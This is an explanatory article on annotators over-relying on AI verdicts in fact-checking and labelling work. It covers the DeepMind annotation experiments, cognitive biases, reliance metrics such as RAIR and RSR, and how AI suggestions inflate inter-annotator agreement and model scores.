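# Over-reliance on AI judgements in fact-checking and labelling

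## What over-reliance on AI means in labelling work

Data labelling means assigning categories or ratings to items such as sentences, images or chatbot replies. Companies and researchers use the labels to train AI systems and measure how well they perform. A fact-checking organisation's published ruling on a politician's claim is also a kind of label. Annotators, who assign the labels, now often see an AI system's judgement of an item before giving their own. If that judgement is wrong, they may repeat the mistake on an item they would have labelled correctly alone, which researchers call over-reliance.

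*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a set of experiments at Google DeepMind, provides a typical case. The annotator must rate one sentence from a chatbot's reply as accurate or inaccurate, with an AI-generated fact-check in a box above it. In the paper's sample box, the AI has split a sentence about strawberries into two claims, that they are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value. According to the box, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. The verdict is "Accurate", with 95% confidence. But an article on berries that the AI quotes further down gives a different figure, with fresh strawberries generally containing between 5 and 50 mg per 100 g. At the bottom of that range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well be right, but an annotator who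 stops reading there won't see the conflicting figure.

### Who assigns the labels

Much of this work falls to crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. Jain and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a platform for paid research studies, from a pool screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The workers had a short tutorial and a comprehension quiz before they began. The gold labels, which researchers treat as correct when they calculate accuracy, came from raters trained in fact verification. Three of them rated each sentence, and the majority decided its label. The AI assistant, a version of Google's 2024 language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, learned from worked fact-checks written by other skilled raters.

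Professional fact-checkers work more slowly and in groups. *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine at three organisations. At PolitiFact, in the United States, a reporter proposes a rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", settles it with an editor, and then submits it to two more editors before a vote. At RMIT ABC Fact Check, in Australia, an expert fact-checker questions a researcher's draft until satisfied, and the whole team then discusses the verdict. FactCheck.org publishes its findings without a graded label, usually after four people have reviewed them. Developers of automatic fact-checkers train their systems on human labels, including verdicts like these, and Soprano and colleagues point out that any systematic error in the labels can pass into the systems.

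### What the annotator may see

An AI fact-check has several layers, and a project can choose how many of them to put on the screen. From least to most leading, they are:

1. Search results: the queries the AI ran and the pages it found, with a snippet from each. The annotator still has to find what matters and judge it.
2. Selected quotations: the few passages the AI picked out as relevant, word for word and with links. The selection may already lean one way.
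3. Reasoning: the sentence broken into separate claims, with a short explanation of how the quotations bear on each.
4. A verdict: "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", for each claim or for the whole sentence.
5. A confidence score: in this system, the share of the AI's repeated attempts at the same sentence that ended in the same verdict. The researchers ran the AI 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 on average.

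The order is based on how much of the annotator's job the AI has already done. A confidence score adds no evidence about strawberries, but it is a strong hint about how much to rely on the verdict above it.

Jain and colleagues also showed some annotators two full fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding "Accurate" and the other "Inaccurate". This arrangement, known as debate, does not fit on this scale because it gives the annotator more of the AI's reasoning than any other arrangement but no single answer to copy.

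### When following the AI is an error

Jain and colleagues treat over-reliance as doing worse with AI help than without it on the same items, when the AI is wrong about them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) use a looser definition in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, counting every case in which a person agrees with an incorrect AI. The stricter definition seems preferable for labelling, because sentences that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. On the low-confidence sentences that the DeepMind assistant got wrong, unassisted crowdworkers were right only about 61% of the time, and it would be odd to blame the AI for mistakes people made without its help.

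Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the annotator answers wrongly even though the AI was right and its help was available. This definition uses no baseline, so it counts every such miss, whether the annotator read the AI's evidence and rejected it or never looked. Average accuracy can conceal both problems. Sophie Bridgers, a DeepMind researcher, explains in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that AI help may raise overall accuracy while making people worse on the items the AI gets wrong.

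Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes the ability to tell these cases apart in its definition. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well, but the paper classes this as compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

Blind deference is adopting the AI's answer without considering whether it is right. It concerns how the annotator reached a label, whereas over-reliance concerns how the labels turn out, so either can occur without the other. An annotator who copies a correct verdict without checking it has deferred blindly but made no error. If an annotator reads every quotation carefully and is then misled by bad reasoning, the mistake still counts towards over-reliance, even though the deference was not blind. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*,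 make a related distinction between "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance, and complain that researchers use one term for both.

Agreeing with an AI is not in itself an error or evidence of reliance. If the annotator marks the strawberry sentence "Accurate", she may have known the answer already, compared the 58.8 mg with the 5 to 50 mg and judged the claim fair, or accepted the AI's verdict after a glance. The label is the same in each case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a person's final answer if their first answer already matched the AI's advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues treat over-reliance as something people do and trust as something they feel, since an annotator who has little trust in an AI may still copy it to save time. *A Decision Theoretic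 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also distinguishes between how often a person follows the AI and how well they tell good advice from bad.

### Three biases on one screen

Psychologists have named several of the mental shortcuts that lead labellers to copy an AI's label. Three of them are easy to confuse because they can all result in the same choice.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to neglect contrary information. The annotator sees "Accurate", assumes that a system that has searched the web must have settled the question, and overlooks the 5 to 50 mg range lower down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

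Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to the first one seen. The blue box is above the sentence, so the annotator will probably read the verdict first. Even if she has no special respect for machines and reads the range, she starts from "Accurate" and asks whether the range is enough to change her mind. A colleague who read the quotations first would have started undecided. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) leaves open whether experts anchor less than crowdworkers.

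Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or favouring information that supports an existing belief, starts before the annotator sees the task. An annotator who has always heard that fruit is full of vitamin C will notice the 58.8 and pay little attention to the 5. The bias can also lead to under-reliance. If the AI's verdict had been "Inaccurate", the same annotator might have found a reason to dismiss it. Fok and Weld describe the same pattern with AI explanations, where people take comfort from those that fit their intuitions and often explain away those that do not.

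Anchoring and confirmation bias need different remedies. Asking for a label before revealing the box should weaken the anchor, but it does not change the annotator's beliefs about fruit. Professional experience does not guarantee protection from either bias. In *Cognitive biases in news making and fact checking*, the European Digital Media Observatory reports a simulation in which twelve journalists and fact-checkers thought aloud as they worked. Anchoring and confirmation bias were among the six biases that proved most relevant.

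### Deference as a way to save effort

Talk of biases suggests that over-reliance is a defect of the mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that it is partly a choice. In their account a person facing an AI's answer can either engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI, or simply rely on the AI. People weigh the effort of engaging against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. A simple way to write the comparison is that checking pays when

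*p × q × v > c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would expose the error, *v* the value to the annotator of a correct label, and *c* the cost of the check in time and effort. (This leaves out the risk that checking talks someone out of a correct answer.) One uncomfortable consequence is that a better AI makes *p* smaller and checking less worthwhile, so the errors that remain are the ones people have least reason to look for.

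Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy and medium mazes, people over-relied as much when the AI highlighted its route as when it gave only an answer. In hard mazes, where solving the puzzle alone was difficult but tracing a highlighted route was easy, highlighting reduced over-reliance. Highlighted routes also led to less over-reliance than written explanations, which were harder to follow, and so did a larger bonus for correct answers. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an easier version of the task, and they valued the AI's explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read. These results fit the idea that people weigh effort against benefit. However, mazes are an unusually favourable test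 because they are low-stakes and fairly enjoyable, and a wrong route visibly runs through a wall. The researchers doubt how far the results apply to tasks such as judging toxicity, where there may be no agreed answer.

The DeepMind experiments give some reason for that doubt. Jain and colleagues paid annotators by the hour, asked them to put quality before speed and warned them that the AI could be wrong. Annotators still over-relied on the AI when they saw its quotations, reasoning and verdicts together. The researchers then offered a bonus worth a full hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among unassisted annotators, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%, so the bonus seems to have increased effort. But it did not reduce over-reliance among annotators who saw the verdicts. One plausible explanation is that annotators who could not easily tell whether their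 own research was better than the AI's thought that following the AI was the best way to earn the bonus.

She would often be correct. Over the whole set of 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and individual crowdworkers in the first round of the study were right 75.1% of the time. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the philosophical version of this thought, the track-record argument. According to this argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you should replace your judgement with its verdict, because mixing in your own reasons only lowers your accuracy. Lange rejects the conclusion, largely because AI systems give few outward signs of failing and a good record can make them look infallible. He thinks people should treat the AI's output as one weighty reason among others. They should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but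 hold back if the question lies outside the field where that advantage was shown, if the system shows recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they know something it has probably not considered.

A labelling project that already has an AI's verdict is paying the annotator for a second opinion. A label copied from the AI adds no information, but it looks like confirmation. If the labels are used to test an AI, copying inflates its score. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a language model averaged 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them. If the labels are used as training data, the AI or its successors are trained on its mistakes as if they were correct answers.

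Copying the AI's answers also weakens the usual safeguard of asking several people. A majority vote raised the unassisted crowdworkers' accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, which was possible only because they made different mistakes. When annotators all copy the same AI answer, they repeat its mistakes, and a majority vote cannot correct them.

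## How reliance is measured in an experiment

Suppose an AI checks 100 claims and gets 80 right. People working alone get 70% right, both on the claims the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Three other groups label the same claims after seeing the AI's verdicts. Groups A and B use the verdicts in different ways, and the third group, the copiers, repeats them.

| | Correct where the AI is right (80 claims) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 claims) | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy if the AI is right on only 60% |
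|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 56 | 14 | 70% | 70% |
| Group A | 72 | 8 | 80% | 70% |
| Group B | 66 | 14 | 80% | 77.5% |
| Copiers | 80 | 0 | 80% | 60% |

Groups A and B relied on the AI differently, although overall accuracy alone would suggest that it helped all three groups equally. On the 20 claims the AI got wrong, group A has six fewer correct answers than people working alone, which is over-reliance. Group B has no fewer correct answers than people working alone on those claims, but it gets 14 of the 80 claims the AI got right wrong, which is under-reliance.

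The last column applies the same habits to harder claims. If *a* is the share of claims the AI gets right, and *r* and *w* are people's accuracy where it is right and where it is wrong, then

*overall accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w*

For group A this gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, no better than working alone. On easier claims, with the AI right 90% of the time, the order reverses, and the copiers score 90%, group A 85% and group B about 81%. Group B's habits therefore lose some accuracy when the AI does well but limit the damage when it turns out worse than expected. This calculation is too simple in treating harder claims as harder only for the AI, but Jain and colleagues did find that the AI's accuracy fell further than people's. On the 280 sentences where their AI was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, about 27 percentage points lower than on the full set, while the majority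 vote of unassisted annotators was only about nine points lower, at 71.3%.

How often people agree with the AI is not enough to measure reliance, because they can agree with it without relying on it. With two possible labels, the unassisted group would match the AI on 62 of the 100 claims without seeing its verdicts, because both would be right on 56 and both wrong on six. The rate of agreement also doesn't determine how accurate people are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its advice. They could score 100% by rejecting only its mistakes, or 33.3% by rejecting only its correct answers.

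A combined score for following good advice and rejecting bad advice can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not measurably depend on whether the AI was right. The paper warns against taking the higher score to mean that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

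### Comparing people with and without the AI

In a one-stage design, annotators see the item and the AI's help together and answer once. A separate group labels the same items without help. Researchers score both groups' answers against the gold labels and split the results by whether the AI was right. In the example, group A's over-reliance appears as a drop in accuracy from 70% to 40% on the claims the AI got wrong.

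Jain and colleagues used this design to compare nine kinds of AI help with no help. They split their annotators into ten groups, so that nobody took part in two conditions. They ran a new unassisted group alongside the others instead of reusing an earlier one, because they thought accuracy might vary with the time of day or improve with practice. Unassisted annotators' accuracy on the full set of sentences did improve, from 75.1% to 82.7% by a later round. If the researchers had compared newly assisted annotators with the old baseline, they would have credited the AI with several points that came from practice.

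The design needs many AI errors, because over-reliance can show up only on sentences the AI got wrong. The DeepMind assistant made only about 236 mistakes in the full set of sentences. The design also yields only group averages, so it can't show whether the AI changed a particular answer. If the AI's help leads five annotators to switch from correct labels to wrong ones and five others to switch from wrong labels to correct ones, the average stays the same.

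Splitting results by the final verdict also ignores everything else the AI shows the annotator. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong verdict may come with useful, even correct, evidence. Suppose the gold label for the strawberry sentence were "Inaccurate". An annotator who rejected the AI's verdict because of the 5 to 50 mg range would count as having resisted the AI, although she found the range in a passage the AI had selected for her. Scoring each quotation and each reasoning step separately would measure reliance better, but each would need its own gold label.

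Scoring every answer as right or wrong hides cases in which AI advice turns a "don't know" into a wrong answer. Annotators in the DeepMind experiments could choose "Can't confidently assess", which the researchers counted as incorrect. An annotator who would have chosen that option when working alone, but copies a wrong verdict from the AI, gets the same score either way, even though the project now has a false label instead of a missing one. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people suspended judgement by about 16 percentage points and the share they answered correctly by about 18. Raising the stakes did not measurably change either effect. An experiment on labelling should therefore report "don't know" answers separately.

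### Asking for an answer before and after

The two-stage design tracks individual answers by having each person answer alone, see the AI's answer and then answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and they used it to study human advice before anyone applied it to AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted before predicting again. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this design and four showed the advice from the start, with some studies doing both.

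The simplest measure from a two-stage experiment is the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines in this way:

*switch rate = answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's*

A high switch rate may be good or bad, depending on the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

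*RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice*

*RSR = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice*

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to follow the AI would score 1 on each. To apply them to the 100 claims, suppose that everyone's first answers are as accurate as the unassisted group's, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. People then start out disagreeing with the AI on 38 claims. They are wrong on 24 of the 80 claims the AI gets right, and right on 14 of the 20 it gets wrong.

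| | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 22 of 38 (58%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Group B | 10 of 38 (26%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Copiers | 38 of 38 (100%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 14 (0%) |

The other 62 claims are excluded because reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matched the AI's. This is sensible, but it leaves only 14 of the 100 claims for calculating the RSR.

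*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) combines the two measures by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice, which in the terms above is RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR). A score of 1 means that people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. The copiers score exactly 1 and group A about 1.6. Group B never follows bad advice, so the denominator is zero and there is no score to show that the group leaves more than half of its own mistakes uncorrected. Reporting RAIR and RSR separately avoids this problem and also shows when they move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on features, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

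Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the measures share a name. With more than two labels, the person and the AI can choose different wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases. Bo and colleagues, whose participants answered five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, include them. They counted switching from one wrong option to the AI's wrong option as over-reliance, and a participant who kept her own wrong option got a higher RSR.

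#### Weight of advice

When annotators give a number instead of a category, such as a quality score for a chatbot's reply, they can move part of the way towards the AI. Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)*

If an annotator gives a reply 40 out of 100, sees that the AI gave it 80 and changes her score to 70, she has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the AI's score, so her weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so it measures how much the advice influenced her but not whether that influence was good.

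Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. In many cases, the advice was deliberately too high or too low. The measured rate of reliance depended heavily on how far people had to move towards the advice for it to count. People relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials if any movement counted, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely. People tended either to barely move or to move nearly all the way, and this variation is lost in an average.

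The formula can also give extreme weights when the first answer is close to the AI's. One participant guessed 600, saw the AI's estimate of 544 and then answered 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded weights above 5 or below −5 when they analysed the weights. When they classified answers as reliance or self-reliance, they also excluded first guesses so close to the advice that people would probably have seen the two as agreeing.

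#### How the first answer changes the second

Every two-stage measure requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which most annotators in a working project never do. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement changes the task. Someone who has already worked on an item is better prepared to spot bad advice, but may also be anchored to their first answer and give good advice too little weight. They suspect that this anchoring helps explain their own results, where people who saw the AI's advice without explanations corrected only about 30% of their initial mistakes when the AI was right.

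Bo and colleagues chose the two-stage design to imitate a student who attempts a problem before consulting a chatbot. They thought that crowdworkers who saw the advice at once would make too little effort and show artificially high over-reliance. Others worry about the design because it prompts this extra effort. Whether the over-reliance is artificial depends on the workplace. If a labelling project displays a verdict as soon as the annotator opens an item, the experiment needs to reproduce low effort too, and a two-stage test will probably make over-reliance look milder than it is. As a compromise, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating each person's likely first answer from the answers of people who worked without AI. This removes the interruption, but replaces an observed answer with an estimate.

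### Following too often or on the wrong occasions

People may lose accuracy because they follow the AI too often, or because they follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong items. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct the first problem, but the second requires helping them recognise its mistakes.

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the item, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever of the two answers has the better expected result. The comparison uses four scores:

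- The baseline is the score of the AI alone or of people alone, whichever is better. For the 100 claims it is 80.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. At best, she sides with the AI in the 24 disagreements where it is right and with the person in the other 14. She scores 94, because both are wrong on the remaining six claims.
- The constrained benchmark is the best she could do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
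- The actual score is what the real people achieved.

Two losses follow from these scores, each expressed as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline:

*reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)*

*discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)*

Group A sided with the AI in 22 of the 38 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also sided with the AI 22 times would have done so only when the AI was right, and would have scored 92. Group A's reliance loss is therefore 2 ÷ 14, or 14%, and its discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 14, or 86%. Group B sided with the AI only ten times but was right each time. Its loss is all reliance loss, as is the copiers', because Group B followed the AI too rarely and the copiers followed it too often.

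Group A over-relies according to the comparison with unassisted people, but slightly under-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, because it followed the AI 22 times when the ideal was 24. Both descriptions are correct. Group A followed the AI six times when it should not have, and failed to follow it eight times when it should have. A warning to trust the AI less might prevent some of the six errors but would probably add to the eight.

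The score of 94 optimistically assumes that something on the screen shows who is right in every disagreement. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, if an AI's errors have no recognisable pattern, the best policy is always to follow the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. The benchmark would then fall to 80, and nobody could do better than by copying the AI. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper estimate, in which they treat every case as fully predictable, and a lower one, in which they group similar cases and test the resulting rule on held-back data. They report the upper estimate and use the lower one to check their conclusions.

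Guo and colleagues' method changed how some published experiments are interpreted. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people LSAT questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations to the advice did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging when to follow it. In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so no screen design could have improved much on the AI alone.

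They also reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues that compared the one-stage and two-stage designs. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and the original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and those who saw it from the start. In the reanalysis, answering first brought people's rate of reliance closer to the ideal but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. This supports the suspicion that asking for a first answer changes the reliance being measured.

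The method only works if people answer before seeing the AI's answer and then choose between the two, so it can't handle a third label or a score in between. Researchers also can't tell from a large discrimination loss whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

### Why copying belongs in the comparison

Groups A and B both score ten points higher than people working alone, so researchers who made only that comparison would report two successes. But the copiers also score 80%, without reading the claims. Researchers can calculate the copiers' score without recruiting anyone, because it equals the AI's accuracy on the same items.

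Schemmer and colleagues give the condition under which people add something to the AI. Provided that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, people and AI together beat the AI alone when

*RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA*

where *IA* is the number of items on which the person began right and the AI was wrong, and *CA* the number on which the person began wrong and the AI was right. The left side counts the AI's mistakes that people overruled, and the right side counts the correct verdicts they threw away. Group A overruled eight mistakes and threw away eight correct verdicts. Group B did 14 of each. In both groups the annotators' work cancelled itself out. On the harder claims, group A would overrule 16 mistakes and throw away six correct verdicts, and so finish ten points ahead of the copiers. It would still be no better than people alone, so it would not achieve complementarity, which means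 beating both.

Copying is also a useful test of the measures. Participants who always copy the AI have the highest possible switch rate, a perfect RAIR and no under-reliance, so they would rank first in an experiment that reported only those figures.

The comparison needs enough items on which the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' AI, a conventional text classifier, identified fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they chose the 16 reviews for each participant so that it was wrong on half. Bo and colleagues also gave wrong advice on half of their LSAT questions. Otherwise, each participant would have seen very few errors. But this selection also lowers the score a participant would get by always copying the AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, copying would have scored 50%, compared with about 86% on an ordinary mix of reviews. Participants who saw the classifier's advice without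 explanations scored 53.9%, slightly more than they would have by copying.

Researchers can adjust for this by using the AI's usual share of correct advice, instead of the experiment's, in the formula for overall accuracy at the start of this section. This adjustment assumes that people would check just as carefully if errors were rare. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If so, they will check less when the AI is usually right, and the adjusted figure will overstate how carefully they would check at work.

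## Suggested labels and agreement between annotators

Measures such as RAIR and RSR need gold labels, which most labelling projects don't have because they hire annotators to produce the labels. Most projects instead give the same items to several people and measure how often they agree. The copiers in the 100-claim example would have perfect agreement, even though they all get the same 20 claims wrong.

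Copying the AI's label takes the least effort under pre-labelling (or pre-annotation), in which the AI fills in a label and the annotator accepts or changes it. The practice is much older than language models. The makers of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences marked up for grammar, tested it in 1993 with a program that tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that annotators in that test agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected the program's output. The Treebank's makers concluded that correcting was faster and gave better labels, and grammar projects in other languages adopted the method. But two people who correct the same output may also agree because they have both missed the same mistakes.

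### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who label at random still agree some of the time. If they toss coins to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", they will match on about half the items. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, removes this chance agreement:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is the sum, across all labels, of the share of items to which one annotator gave the label multiplied by the share to which the other gave it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

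Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is very common. If two annotators each mark 90% of sentences "accurate", their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they then agree on 85% of sentences, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports this problem in a comparison of three language models as evaluators. In one category the models agreed on a high percentage of answers, but kappa was low because the answers were so unbalanced. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all categories, and researchers often require at least 0.60 to call agreement strong.

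Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, which suits crowdwork, where different people may label each item. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that four stars against five counts for less than one star against five. Neither alpha nor Cohen's kappa takes the correct answer into account, and both count agreement the same whether annotators reached a label separately or took it from the same suggestion.

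### An experiment with suggested themes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara at MIT, measured how much suggestions change the labels people choose. In it, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on 400 quotes. Half the quotes came from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and half from conversations held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. Annotators used a codebook, a list of themes with definitions. The New York codebook had 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" (as an influence on someone's health decisions) and "Mistrust or Skepticism" (about vaccines), and the Boston one had 41. A quote could have several labels or none. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

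A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had proposed for the New York quotes. One saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with AI named as the source, and the third saw the labels already highlighted among the options. The researchers repeated the plain-text version twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and once with GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

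The measure of influence was, for each quote, the share of the AI's labels that the annotators also applied, averaged over the quotes.

| Votes needed for a label to count | GPT-4's labels also chosen without suggestions | GPT-4's labels also chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. At three votes, neither the format nor telling people that the tags came from an AI made much difference. Highlighting mattered more for full consensus. All five annotators chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the labels were highlighted, and 8% when they saw no suggestions. Llama's suggestions also influenced annotators, with an overlap of 65% at three votes.

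The suggestions did not save time. Unassisted annotators spent an average of 54.3 seconds on each New York quote. Those with highlighted labels took 66.2 seconds, those with GPT-4's labels as text about 78, and those with Llama's 91.1. On the Boston quotes, the average rose from 72.2 seconds without suggestions to 84.4 with them. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the difference.

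People who saw suggestions for the New York quotes felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task and the community better, with small to medium effects. But the failure rate on test questions mixed into the task was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers took this as some reassurance that suggestions hadn't stopped people from understanding the basic task. However, they had chosen test questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot agreed (13 or 14 people out of 15 for the New York quotes). Questions that easy will catch an annotator who isn't reading, but probably not one who reads the quote and then defers to the AI because the answer is unclear.

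#### The effect on GPT-4's score

The researchers then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the AI's uses of a label that match the key) and recall (the share of the label's uses in the key that the AI also found).

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose a label applies to 10 quotes in the key, and the AI applies it to 20, including 8 of those 10. Precision is 40%, recall is 80% and F1 is 0.53. F1 is closer to the lower of the two figures, so an AI can't score well by applying a label to everything.

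Averaged over the 20 New York labels, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The models' answers were identical in both comparisons, and only the human labels used to score them had changed. The starting scores depend on two models that are now old, but the size of the increase mainly reflects how people responded to the suggestions.

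GPT-4's suggestions would also have changed the conclusions of anyone studying the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" had 4 quotes without the suggestions, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. With them, it had 19 and tied for second.

The experiment is strong evidence that the suggestions influenced annotators, but it doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The codebook leaves room for interpretation, and crowdworkers' agreement before the experiment, measured by alpha, was low to medium. There were no expert gold labels, so nobody knows whether 4 or 19 is nearer the truth, or whether 0.47 is a fair score for GPT-4. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (an F1 of 0.62) than either matched the unassisted crowd, which suggests that the models applied some definitions similarly to each other but differently from the crowd. Schroeder and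 colleagues suspect this happened with "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4 began with an F1 of only 0.20. If they are right, people who accepted its suggestions were applying GPT-4's version of the concept.

### How copying raises agreement

Agreement between annotators can rise substantially without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two annotators and an AI label true-or-false items, half of them true. Each is right 70% of the time on both true and false items, and their errors are independent.

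Working alone, the annotators are both right on 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the items, and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With only two possible labels, their labels also match when both are wrong, so they agree on 58% of items in total. Chance agreement is 50%, which makes kappa 0.08 ÷ 0.5, or 0.16. The AI also matches each annotator on 58% of items. Anyone who used one annotator's labels as the answer key would report the AI as 58% accurate, although it is right 70% of the time.

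Now suppose each annotator sees the AI's label and copies it on a random 60% of items.

1. Each annotator's accuracy is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 70%, which is still 70%.
2. Both of them copy on 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the items, and there they always agree. On the other 64% they agree at the old rate of 58%, because their labels come from independent sources. Total agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.58, or about 73%.
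3. Kappa is therefore 0.23 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.46, nearly three times what it was.
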